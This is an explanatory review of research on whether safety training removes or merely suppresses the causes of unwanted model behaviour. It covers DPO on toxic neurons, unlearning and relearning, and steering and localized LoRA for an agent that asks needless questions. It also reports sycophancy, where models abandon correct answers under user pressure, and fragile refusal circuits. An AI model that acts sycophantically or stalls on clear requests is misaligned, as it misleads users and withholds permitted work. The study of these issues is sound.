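Pasichnyk's results only partly support the conclusion that gradients are a reliable guide to which layers to leave alone. The three worst sets consisted entirely of groups outside the top three by gradient. But the second-best set contained two of the three groups with the smallest gradients, and the group ranked sixth of seven appeared in all of the three best sets. The best and worst sets also differed by only 38 images out of 10,000, and training one set corrected a net 9 errors in this experiment, compared with 22 in an earlier one.

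A layer's total gradient is a coarse measure because gradients vary so much between the individual entries in its weight matrices. In the early layers of two Qwen models, Sehanobish and Lovering found that the top 0.1% of entries held about 40 to 80 times as much of the squared gradient as a random 0.1%. Gradients could therefore be useful for choosing individual entries even if they are a poor way to choose layers.

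### Using gradients to decide what to train

Gradient importance is most useful when a developer can train only a very small part of a model and wants it to learn a known objective. The developer should compute the gradients on the kind of examples that training will use, then compare the result with random sets drawn from the same layers and types of matrix. If the developer can train more of the model, the choice of parts may not matter enough to justify the effort.

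Gradients on the target task do not measure how training will affect the model's other abilities. After GRPO on GSM8K, full LoRA lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 from about 49% to 34.2%, while training 10,000 chosen entries raised it to 53.8%. Full LoRA raised the 7B model's accuracy on the same test by 11.2 points, so restricting training was not always necessary to avoid damage. For the workspace agent, gradients on corrected replies could show where a small adapter would quickly learn to act without asking, but not whether the agent would still ask when two drafts fit the request.

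## Does safety training remove the cause of unwanted behaviour or work around it?

A developer who follows the gradient can stop a behaviour without changing the parts that cause it. In the earlier two-part example of the workspace agent, part C added 3 to the score for asking a question and part D added 2 to the score for acting. Training that rewards acting can raise D's weight from 1 to 1.6, so D adds 3.2 and the agent acts. But C still adds 3, so in a new workspace where D's input falls from 1 to 0.9, D adds only 2.88 and the agent asks its needless question again. If the developer had removed C instead, the agent would act in both workspaces without changing D.

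The difference between removing a cause and outweighing it matters more when the unwanted behaviour is abusive text or dangerous advice. Developers mostly judge safety training by a model's outputs, which can't show which of the two happened unless a test happens to include an input that brings the behaviour back. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Position*. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them. The pictures became more varied, but the model was unchanged and still biased. Safety training does change the model, so researchers have to look inside it to find out what happened to the cause.

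### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this for toxic language in a version of GPT-2 with 24 layers and 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer. Each neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines what activates it, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream. If $x$ is the residual stream and $\sigma$ a nonlinear function that stays close to zero for negative inputs, the neuron adds

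$$m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(x \cdot k_i)$$

The researchers looked for neurons that promote toxic language in four steps:

1. They trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments, which people had labelled toxic or not. From the model's last-layer activations, it classified 94% of unseen comments correctly.
2. The probe is itself a direction in the residual stream. They compared it with every value vector in the model and kept the 128 most similar.
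3. They converted the top vectors into the words that each makes more likely, which were mostly insults, swear words and sexual terms.
4. They subtracted one of these vectors from the last layer while the model wrote. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

The last step shows that the vector's direction influences the output. It doesn't show how much toxicity the neuron normally causes, because the researchers chose how much to subtract and subtracted it whether or not the neuron was active.

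They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations, which lowered the toxicity score to 0.208. The toxic value vectors hardly changed, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But the toxic neurons became less active because small changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from their key vectors.

In an invented example, a neuron's key vector is (1, 0) and the residual stream is (2, 1). Their dot product is 2, which GPT-2's nonlinear function turns into an activation of about 1.95. If earlier layers add an offset of (−3, 0) to the stream, the dot product becomes −1 and the activation about −0.16. The neuron then adds almost nothing to the stream, although its weights haven't changed.

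Lee, Bai and colleagues were surprised to find that the value vectors in earlier layers had moved in the opposite direction to the offset. Most of the neurons these vectors belong to were inactive, and in GPT-2 an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation, which reverses the direction of whatever it adds to the stream. If 1,000 neurons have an activation of −0.1 and each value vector moves by 0.01 against the offset, together they shift the stream by 1 in the direction of the offset. Gradient descent produces this pattern because the gradient for a value vector is the activation times the gradient for the layer's output. A negative activation therefore reverses the update, then reverses its effect again when the neuron writes to the stream.

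The result fits the earlier distinction between causal importance and gradient importance. Any change that makes toxic continuations less likely lowers the loss, and adjusting any of thousands of unrelated neurons could lower it slightly. Lee, Bai and colleagues suggest that DPO spread the changes so thinly because it penalises departures from the original model's behaviour.

### How much of the effect do the toxic neurons explain?

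In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the fall in toxicity came from lower activity in the toxic neurons in four models. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. The last column of the table shows the toxicity score when they did the same for every neuron whose contribution to the toxic direction had fallen during DPO.

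| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction explained | All toxicity-reducing neurons patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons explain at most a quarter of the reduction. The two studies therefore give conflicting explanations of how DPO works. In the first account, the model mainly avoids activating neurons that promote toxicity. Yang and colleagues found that the model also more strongly activates neurons that push away from toxic words, and that most of the reduction comes from small shifts across the whole network. They imitated this without training by changing the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each,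 which reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models but somewhat lowered the quality of the text.

The toxic neurons still matter more than most. In GPT-2, these 256 neurons are 0.26% of the total but account for 24% of the reduction. The results in the last column are less informative than they look, because the researchers selected only neurons that had moved in the right direction, leaving out those that worked against the reduction. The selected neurons are also more than half of all MLP neurons, so patching them was likely to reproduce most of DPO's effect.

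The patching test also measures the effect of DPO's changes to the toxic neurons, not how much toxicity those neurons caused beforehand. If DPO barely changed a neuron, the test would attribute only a small share of the effect to it, even if it had been a major cause of toxicity. Ablating the same neurons in the original models would show how much toxicity they caused. The studies agree that in all the models, training left the value vectors that promote toxic words almost unchanged, and this is the finding that matters most for safety.

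### Is fine-tuning usually this shallow?

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested this in small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance. In one case, they built a model that counts how often one letter appears in a string, using a tool that converts a program directly into a transformer's weights. They then fine-tuned the model to count a different letter.

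In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount. If the second letter always appears two more times than the first, a model can count the first letter and add 2 instead of counting the second. When the first letter appears three times, it will answer 5, which is right on this data but wrong on strings without that pattern. The researchers found that fine-tuning often produced this kind of shortcut. They call the added step a wrapper because the original ability still works underneath it. A simple probe could still read the old answer from the model's activations.

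Wrappers were usually confined to a few weights or neurons, often in the second half of the model, whereas DPO spread its changes throughout GPT-2. Lee, Bai and colleagues suggest that DPO's penalty explains the difference, since ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty and can make larger changes in one place. The original mechanism survives in both cases, even when the changes are spread throughout the model.

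*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* and Gupta and Gupta's more recent audit also found that larger models mostly kept their existing mechanisms. Chen and colleagues, however, saw bigger changes in Mistral's circuits when the model started with low accuracy. Most safety training probably leaves existing mechanisms in place, because it trains the model to choose between kinds of text it can already produce.

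Several of these researchers found that such changes are easy to undo, and Biderman and colleagues cite similar evidence for the safety training of large language models.

### Removing facts where the model looks them up

If safety training leaves the cause in place, developers might do better to find the cause and train that. The best evidence for this approach comes from unlearning, which aims to make a model lose a fact rather than just stop stating it. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that earlier attempts often targeted the wrong parts of the model because they used the wrong causal test.

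When a model answers "Which sport does this athlete play?", early and middle MLP layers look up the athlete and add information about the sport to the residual stream. Later heads and MLP layers extract that information and turn it into the answer. Causal tracing and attribution patching measure effects on the final answer, so they can give high scores to the parts that extract the information. If training disables only those parts, the information remains in the residual stream, where other parts could use it to answer a differently worded question.

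Guo and colleagues separated the two stages in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They trained a probe at every layer to predict which of three sports an athlete plays. The probes' accuracy rose quickly from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8, so they treated the MLP layers in that range as the lookup stage. This method needs a small set of possible answers, so for the more varied facts in CounterFact they used patching, first to find the components that affect the answer directly, and then to find the MLP layers that affect it through those components.

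The methods did select different parts. On one CounterFact task, attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the MLP layers that extract facts but 9% of those in the layers that look them up. Causal tracing selected 30% of the weights in the extraction layers and 36% in the lookup layers.

The researchers then trained only the selected components, with the same number of weights for each selection method. The training loss also included other facts and ordinary text, to preserve the model's performance on them. The table shows the results of training a model to forget which athletes play basketball. The second and fourth columns give the percentage of those athletes for whom the model still answered "basketball", so lower is better.

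| Components trained | Original prompt | Other athletes' sports, accuracy | Multiple-choice prompt | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Random | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

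Training the components selected by attribution patching seemed to make the model forget every basketball player, but it still picked the right sport in 77% of multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup layers instead lowered this to 11%, which is strong evidence against choosing components only by their effect on the answer. There is weaker evidence that developers need to locate the fact at all, because training the whole model lowered the figure to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports.

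Random components did badly even on the original prompt, but Guo and colleagues trained them with settings tuned for causal tracing. Random components might have done better with settings tuned for them.

The advantage was larger when the goal was to replace the sport of 16 or 64 athletes with a wrong one. On multiple-choice prompts, models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often after training the lookup layers than after any of the alternatives in the main comparison. The researchers also retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten information returned if the earlier training had targeted the components identified by causal tracing, compared with about 20% if it had targeted the lookup layers.

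This relearning result supports lookup over causal tracing, but again not clearly over simpler choices. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues describe training the whole model, all MLP layers or random components as competitive with training the lookup layers. The other relearning tests could not separate the methods, because every model recovered completely when all the athletes had played the same sport, and no model recovered more than 7% on CounterFact.

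Probes give some direct evidence about the mechanism. After training on the components from causal tracing, probes could still recover the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly. They usually could not after training on the lookup layers. This test is somewhat biased towards the lookup layers, because the researchers chose them by probing for where the sport first appears, but the multiple-choice results don't have this bias.

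### Does it help to know where a model stores a fact?

Later researchers tested this by deciding in advance where a model would store a fact. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, used questions and answers about invented authors:

1. They trained a model on the facts it should keep.
2. They chose a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the facts it should later forget.
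3. They trained the model to forget those facts by changing either the same 10% or a different random 10%.

The two random sets shared no vectors, which avoids the overlap that weakened the circuit comparisons in Mistral. The researchers scored each run on how well the model forgot one set of facts while keeping the other. Across four unlearning methods and two models, training the true location was never significantly better than training the wrong one. With one common method, the scores in Llama were 0.619 for the true location and 0.625 for the wrong one.

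Lee, Hwang and colleagues then tried a more direct objective. They trained each MLP layer to produce the same output as in the model that had never seen the facts. Training the wrong location achieved this about as well as training the right one. They conclude that a model can forget through many sets of weights. This is a stronger result than the small difference between circuit and random training on hazardous biology, because here the researchers knew where the facts were.

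In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in its original weights or in an added LoRA. They could detect where a fact was with high accuracy, but the detected location was the better place to train for only 17 of 36 facts. The LoRA was the better place for 35 of the 36, so the result mainly shows that one place was easier to train wherever the fact was. If the researchers planted half of the facts in each place, as their 18 matched pairs suggest, agreement had to be close to half.

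Qian and colleagues also compared their way of choosing weights with ten others. Their method uses gradients to predict how much the planned update to each group of weights would help the model forget and how much it would harm other abilities. It scored higher in 19 of 20 comparisons, but beat random selection by only 0.005 with one unlearning objective and 0.007 with another. Random selection beat seven of the other nine methods. One of those seven, which draws partly on Guo and colleagues' work, trailed the new method by 0.111 and 0.132. In a different set of tests, though, it had a higher average than the new method under a third objective. These scores come from outputs without relearning, so they don't test the main advantage that Guo and colleagues reported.

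### Lasting removal may need more precision

A model's outputs can look equally good whether unlearning changed the weights that store the information or other weights, but the information may return more easily in one case than in the other. To look for this difference, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, planted the personal details of invented people in known weights of two models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, and applied several unlearning methods.

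The precision score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight holding the information has a higher change score than a randomly chosen other weight. A method that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5. In the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515 on email addresses, although it made the model forget almost as well as a version of unlearning that could change only the weights holding the information. That version scored 0.915, and its model leaked the fewest forgotten addresses after further training on other people's details.

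Boglioni and colleagues infer that precision makes unlearning last. Their evidence is limited because the precise version also used a different training objective from the others, and they did not try that objective on a random set of the same size. For phone numbers and driver's licences, the best existing method resisted leakage as well as the precise version did. A fairer test would be to repeat Lee, Hwang and colleagues' comparison of true and wrong locations, then measure how much each model relearns.

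Other work suggests that changing the stored information itself can matter. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), a benchmark, identified vectors in two models that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly kept the models from using them, much as DPO did with toxic neurons. Ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) studied how to make models that process images and text forget particular people without losing other knowledge. It reports that training MLP layers chosen with causal tracing and other tests was important for doing this.

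How well unlearning works may depend on the model itself. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models using the same data and unlearning methods. Models that represented the unwanted and wanted knowledge more separately lost less of the wanted knowledge. If two facts depend on the same weights, a developer can't learn how to remove only one of them just by finding those weights.

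### Comparing with a model that never learned it

How quickly a model relearns something is a useful test of whether it was removed, but a model can also learn a fact quickly because the fact is easy. The best comparison is with a model that never saw the unwanted data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) made this comparison for Korean and for multiplication and division. After standard unlearning, models quickly recovered these abilities when retrained. The researchers then trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the outputs of each unlearned model. The new model behaved like the unlearned one but learned the missing abilities much more slowly.

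The new model learns from the old one's behaviour, so little in its training would teach it a mechanism that the old one no longer uses. Developers can therefore get much closer to removing a cause without knowing where it is, though training a new model takes far more compute than editing an existing one.

*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) compared unlearned models with models retrained without the data by moving in a straight line from the weights of one to those of the other and measuring forgetting along the way. If forgetting changes smoothly, the two models probably work in similar ways. For most unlearning methods it did not change smoothly, even when both models performed similarly on other tasks. The exception was negative preference optimization, which adapts DPO to use only examples of unwanted answers, without better answers for comparison.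 It is also one of the methods for which Lee, Hwang and colleagues found no benefit from training the true location.

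## Do safety corrections work better when aimed at the causal parts?

Unlearning experiments can target a stored fact, but many unwanted behaviours are decisions that depend on the whole prompt. To correct such a decision, a developer would have to find the parts of the model that cause it. Zavattari and colleagues found these parts in the agent that asks needless questions, then compared training only those parts with training the whole model.

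### Finding a direction that makes the agent act

Each test case gives the agent a one-line instruction and a workspace with three items. The cases come in pairs with the same instruction. In one workspace the instruction clearly refers to one item, and in the other it is ambiguous. The agent must reply with either an action or a question. A fixed rule labels each reply using the right answer, and two human annotators mostly agreed with its labels.

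The method compares needless questions with direct actions, so it only works on models that produce both. Five of the thirteen model families tested qualified. Most of the others always asked a question, never asked one, or ignored the reply format. Four of the five asked needless questions on roughly 84% to 90% of clear requests, and Phi-4 did so on roughly 36%.

At every layer, the researchers trained a probe to predict from the last token of the prompt whether the agent was about to ask. The best probes were almost perfect. This is weak evidence about causes, because on Qwen a classifier that saw only the contents of the prompt did nearly as well. The researchers therefore used the probe's weights as a direction $d$ of length one and changed the residual stream $h$ along it:

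$$h' = h + (t - d \cdot h)\,d$$

This sets the component of $h$ along $d$ to a chosen value $t$ and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. Suppose the component averages 4 when the agent asks and 1 when it acts. The smaller of two doses sets it to 1, and the larger overshoots by the same gap of 3, setting it to −2. The researchers chose the layer and dose on training cases, then tested them once on held-out needless questions.

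| Model | Layer (depth in the model) | Questions turned into actions, larger dose | Smaller dose | Random directions, smaller dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 (78%) | 97% | 20% | 0 of 74 |
| gemma-2-2b | 21 (81%) | 83% | 12% | 0 of 76 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21 (66%) | 72% | 20% | 0 of 79 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 22 (55%) | 95% | 16% | 0 of 81 |
| Phi-4 | 22 (55%) | 100% | 75% | 0 of 24 |

Random directions flipped at most one case at any layer of any model, but this control has two weaknesses. It used only the smaller dose, and it barely moved the activation because the two groups have nearly the same average along a random direction. The control shows that the procedure itself does no harm, but an equally large push in a random direction might have had some effect.

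A better comparison is a "style" direction, the difference between the model's activations under a system prompt to always ask and under one to never ask. At the smaller dose on Qwen, the style direction flipped 5 of 74 cases and the probe's direction flipped 15. On gemma, the style direction flipped all 76 cases and the probe's direction flipped 9. So a direction learned from the agent's mistakes is not always the most effective one.

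The evidence that depth matters is stronger. On Qwen, changing the probe's direction flipped 97% of cases at layer 28, 23% at layer 24, and none at layers 12 and 20. When Qwen wrote out its replies after the change at layer 28, 95% of them acted on the right item.

### A correct belief that doesn't affect the decision

In four of the five families, the agent's needless questions do not seem to come from wrongly representing the request as ambiguous. A second probe, trained to read from the activations whether the request was ambiguous, classified it as clear in those families even when the agent went on to ask. On Qwen, where negative scores mean "clear", the average score was −2.22 before needless questions and −2.65 before actions.

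Changing this belief had almost no effect. Pushing it strongly towards "clear" removed at most 1 of 74 needless questions on Qwen and none of 76 on gemma. Pushing it towards "ambiguous" caused a question in none of 13 cases on Qwen and 1 of 12 on gemma. The paper describes the belief as causally inert in four model families, but it reports this two-way test for only two of them, and the push towards "ambiguous" was tested on very few cases. The model could also use the same information along another direction that the probe didn't find.

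Unlike in the other four families, Phi-4's belief was much closer to "ambiguous" before needless questions than before actions (−12 compared with −41), so its questions seem to reflect real uncertainty. Better training in recognising ambiguity might help Phi-4, but in the other four families it would target an ability that already works.

### Steering while the agent runs

Developers can still use a model's belief to decide when to intervene, even if that belief has no effect on the model's decision. Zavattari and colleagues built a gate that opens only when one probe classifies the request as clear and the other predicts that the model will ask a question. When the gate opens, the system makes the change along $d$ once, at the last token of the prompt, and the model writes the rest of its reply normally.

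They tested this on Qwen with three sets of 200 new cases, refitting the probes each time. Total failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. In each set, the agent lost only 2 to 4 of about 93 useful questions. These losses matter despite being few, because each time the agent acted on an ambiguous request, which can do more damage than asking a needless question.

Telling the model in the system prompt not to ask unnecessary questions did not help. A simulated supervisor that watched some of the cases had to intervene 80, 66 and 82 times with this instruction and 67, 65 and 72 times without it. Gated steering cut interventions to 9, 0 and 2.

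On gemma, gated steering reduced the supervisor's workload by 89% with the style direction and 63% with the probe's direction. Zavattari and colleagues conclude that the gate makes steering selective and that the best direction to push depends on the model.

### Training the causal layers or all layers

Steering requires the probes to run alongside the agent, so the researchers also tried to build the correction into the weights. They trained two LoRAs per model with the same data and settings. The data contained corrected replies where the agent had made mistakes and its own replies where it had done well. One LoRA covered only a band of layers around the causal site, and the other covered every layer. On Qwen, the first had 3.3 million trainable weights and the second had 15 million.

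Before the runs, the researchers set four criteria that each version had to meet:

- The supervisor's interventions fall by at least half.
- The supervisor's burden falls by at least half.
- The agent loses at most 10 of about 100 useful questions.
- Its score on a 50-item test of other abilities falls by at most 5 points.

Two further criteria compared the confined version with alternatives. It was justified only if it passed with at most a third of the other version's trainable weights and had either no greater burden or less damage. The researchers also had to report its burden next to that of steering.

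Burden counts the supervisor's attention as well as the interventions. If the supervisor watches $W$ of $N$ cases and intervenes in $I$ of them,

$$B = \frac{W + 2I}{N}$$

The table shows how many runs met all four of the main criteria. Each run repeats the whole process with new data.

| Model | LoRA on causal layers | LoRA on all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 (lost 11 to 14 useful questions) |
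| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 (never asked again) | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 (lost 12 to 15 useful questions) | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 (lost 51 to 92 useful questions) | 2 of 3 (lost 15 in the other) |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 (burden fell by 28%, 49.5% and 72%) | 3 of 3 |

Training all layers passed in 9 of the 13 runs, and training the causal layers passed in 4. During localization, a change at one layer had flipped most needless questions in every model, but that success did not predict whether training the surrounding layers would work.

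The confined version failed in several ways. Gemma and Mistral-Nemo mostly learned to stop asking questions, even when the request was unclear. OLMo-3 stopped asking needless questions but also lost some useful ones. On Phi-4 the result varied from run to run, partly because of how the study measures burden. In the first Phi-4 run, the supervisor watched 61 of 200 cases and intervened in 10, which gave a burden of 0.405. If the edit had removed every intervention but the supervisor had still watched 61 cases, burden would have fallen by only 25%. Total failures in the three runs fell by 64%, 61% and 91%, so the edit was more successful than the pass rate suggests.

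The gap between the two versions on Qwen is also smaller than three passes to none suggests. In one run, the all-layer version lost 11 useful questions, just over the limit of 10. When the researchers retrained the confined version twice with new random seeds, it passed both times, but in one run it lost exactly 10. A clearer difference is that the all-layer version introduced a new fault. In 9 to 15 of 100 conversations, the agent repeated a question that the user had already answered.

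Even on Qwen, the comparison can't show that the causal location was responsible. The confined LoRA trained fewer layers as well as different ones, and the researchers did not train a LoRA on an equally wide band elsewhere in the model. Width mattered on gemma, where a band of 3 layers was too narrow to learn the corrections. Bands of 8 to 12 layers learned them but also stopped the agent from asking any questions, and only a band of 18 of the model's 26 layers kept the useful ones.

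The cause of a fault may also lie outside the weights. The researchers first planned to study agents that repeated a question after receiving an answer, which happened in 45% to 67% of conversations in three models. In the two models they checked, the fault disappeared once the software showed the agent its own earlier question.

### Two rules that failed to predict the outcome

After Qwen and gemma gave opposite results, the researchers looked for a measurement that developers could use to choose the kind of training in advance. Their first rule used the cosine similarity between the probe's direction and the style direction, which was about 0.12 on Qwen and 0.52 on gemma. If the similarity is low, a narrow edit should be able to change the decision without changing the general habit of asking. OLMo-3 had a similarity of 0.07, so the rule predicted that the confined version would pass and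 the all-layer version would lose too many useful questions, but the opposite happened.

The second rule used depth, because later layers might undo part of an edit made in the middle of a model. The causal effect had peaked about 80% of the way through Qwen and gemma but 53% of the way through OLMo-3. Both rules correctly predicted that the confined version would fail on Mistral-Nemo. On Phi-4, the first rule predicted a pass and the second predicted the loss of too many useful questions. In the first run, the confined version lost 9 useful questions, which was within the limit, but failed on burden, so both rules were wrong about Phi-4. The researchers kept to an earlier decision not to fit a third rule.

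The evidence against the first rule is strong, because all three OLMo-3 runs contradicted it. The evidence against the depth rule is less settled, because the second Phi-4 run lost 11 useful questions, as the rule had predicted, while the third passed everything. The researchers also kept the predictions in their own notes rather than filing them with an outside registry. Even so, a developer with a sixth model would have no tested way to choose between the two versions except to train both and compare them.

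### Editing toxic text in random and traced layers

*On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models* (Das, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison with random locations, which the agent study lacks. The researchers chose about 1,300 prompts that look harmless but usually lead GPT-2 XL to write something toxic. Causal tracing, which added noise to the most provocative phrase in each prompt, showed the largest effects in the first six MLP layers.

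They then used MEMIT to edit either the traced layers or random ones so that the model would respond to each prompt with a fixed refusal to engage. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations and the perplexity on the edited prompts. Lower is better for both.

| Layers edited | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.2 |
| One random layer (average of five runs) | 47.5% | 88.1 |
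| One traced layer | 56.2% | 88.6 |
| Several random layers | 28.6% | 106.1 |
| Several traced layers | 53.4% | 105.6 |

Random layers gave the larger reduction at almost the same perplexity. The single-layer result is the more reliable of the two because it is an average over several random choices. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that, for facts, the tracing effect did not predict where an edit would work.

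Das and colleagues noticed that the randomly edited models sometimes produced degenerate text, a problem that perplexity had not revealed. An automated judge also rated these models' continuations as less coherent than those from models with edits to the traced layers. Incoherent text is rarely toxic, so some of the reduction in toxicity may come from damage to the model.

Tracing looked more useful when the researchers tried to delete the toxic response instead of replacing it. They lowered the probability of the first toxic word without supplying an alternative, and compared doing this in the traced layers with doing it in layers chosen at random from the first 15. On about 100 prompts, deletion in the traced layers left 22.3% of continuations toxic with a perplexity of 102.4, compared with 19.4% and 125.9 for the random layers. The traced layers gave more natural text but slightly more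 toxicity. A developer might reasonably prefer that result, though the researchers did not test either edit on new prompts.

### Pinpoint tuning for sycophancy

An earlier paper, *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024), seems to show a clearer success. It studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Llama-2-13B almost always apologised, and it switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 81% of questions.

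Their method, pinpoint tuning, has two stages. They first measured how much each attention head directly contributes to an apology. To do this, they replaced the head's output on the challenge with its output on a supportive version, "I do think that is true, are you sure?", while holding the other heads fixed. About 4% of heads had a noticeable effect, and ablating the most important ones one after another reduced apologies from 100% to 18%. They then trained the model to keep correct answers and revise wrong ones, updating only the top 64 heads.

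In the table, confidence measures how often the model stands by its first answer, and truthfulness measures how often it keeps a correct one.

| Parts trained | Confidence | Truthfulness | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 18.9% | 33.9% |
| All weights | 61.6% | 84.1% | 25.3% |
| Top 64 heads | 71.9% | 86.7% | 35.5% |
| 64 random heads (average of five sets) | 60.1% | 74.1% | not reported |
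| LoRA on the whole model | 70.0% | 79.7% | 37.9% |
| LoRA on the top 64 heads | 86.3% | 86.2% | 36.9% |

The random heads achieved more than four fifths of the improvement on both measures of sycophancy. This is more striking than the instability of their results, which Chen and colleagues emphasise. The chosen heads were better by 11.8 points on confidence and 12.7 on truthfulness, which is 1.6 and 2.7 times the standard deviation among the random sets. With only five random sets, the advantage on truthfulness is probably real, but the advantage on confidence may not be.

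The smaller loss of other abilities also doesn't seem to depend on finding the right heads. LoRA on the whole model preserved mathematical ability at least as well as pinpoint tuning did. The random sets of heads have no GSM8K score, but tuning them gave slightly higher accuracy before the user's challenge than tuning the chosen heads (49.5% compared with 47.0%). As in CircuitKIT's fine-tuning experiment, limiting the size of the change may be enough to preserve other abilities.

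Pinpoint tuning changed the cause it targeted. When the patching was repeated after training, the direct effect of one leading head had fallen from 3.8% to 0.6%, so other parts of the model had not simply learned to outweigh it. But the correction barely carried over to a different set of questions, in which the user states an opinion first. The model agreed with the user on 81.3% of these, compared with 83.5% before training. Training all the weights gave about the same result, 80.7%.

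*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) retested pinpoint tuning on SmolLM3-3B with true-or-false questions. The method reduced the share of answers that changed under the user's influence from about 24% to 3%. With a different prompt, which also asked the model to predict how often it would give each answer, the share was 19%. Accuracy under that prompt was lower than before training, by 12 points when the user stated a view and 15 points when the user didn't. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples without selecting heads brought the share to 1% under the first prompt and 2% under the second, and improved accuracy under both. Mytsyk and colleagues trained each version only once, but their results are a reason not to judge a localized correction by its performance on the prompts used to train it.

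Redundancy could explain why random heads do so well. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports a group of three attention heads that can substitute for one another when a model gives a sycophantic answer. The ten most important heads together accounted for only 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of whole layers.

### A refusal circuit that favours compliance by itself

A circuit can also seem to fully explain a safety behaviour in one test but fail in another. Seth and colleagues used CircuitKIT to look for the circuit that makes Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. They scored how strongly the model prefers refusing to complying, and compared the scores on 265 pairs of harmful and harmless requests.

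When they patched everything outside the circuit with activations from the harmless request, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference in the score, more than random sets of the same size did. When they set everything outside the circuit to zero instead, the score fell below its level on harmless requests, so what remained of the model favoured compliance.

The two tests probably disagree because zeroing, like pruning, also removes whatever the other components contribute to both kinds of request, and refusal may depend on some of that. The circuit was also large, with 256 of the model's 364 components. A developer who trusted the 85% figure and deleted the other 108 to make the model cheaper to run might lose the refusals. The score comes from one run and only compares two kinds of response, so it doesn't show what the cut-down model would write.

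*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of fine-tuning, also found that refusal can't necessarily be protected in the part of a model where it can be restored.

### A guide to intervention or only an explanation?

Researchers disagree about what results like these mean for interpretability. Some regard localization as the first step of a practical method. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a diagnosis that guides intervention on the parts identified, and their survey collects over 200 papers that fit this pattern. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field should judge its findings by the decisions they make possible. They consider targeted fixes among the field's most useful products because retraining a flawed model is expensive and may cause new problems, but they describe such fixes as "not yet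 fully practical".

Some new training methods already target selected layers. To reduce refusals of harmless requests, *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) applies LoRA to only about a third of the layers, choosing the block in which the model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts separate fastest. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) chooses layers by ablating them in the original model. On 11 reasoning tasks, it reports better results than training every layer, with 70% fewer trainable weights. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the choice of layers was responsible, because random sets of components also beat all-layer training in Mistral.

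Others hold that interpretability can explain a model's errors without providing a way to correct them. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 medical case descriptions, 144 of which needed urgent attention. Qwen2.5-7B recognised only 65 of the urgent cases, although a probe on its activations separated urgent from harmless cases with a score of 0.982, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. At the highest strength, steering along a direction computed from the model's correct and missed cases fixed 19 of its 79 misses but made 4 correct answers wrong. At a lower strength it fixed 5, fewer than the 7 that a random direction fixed.

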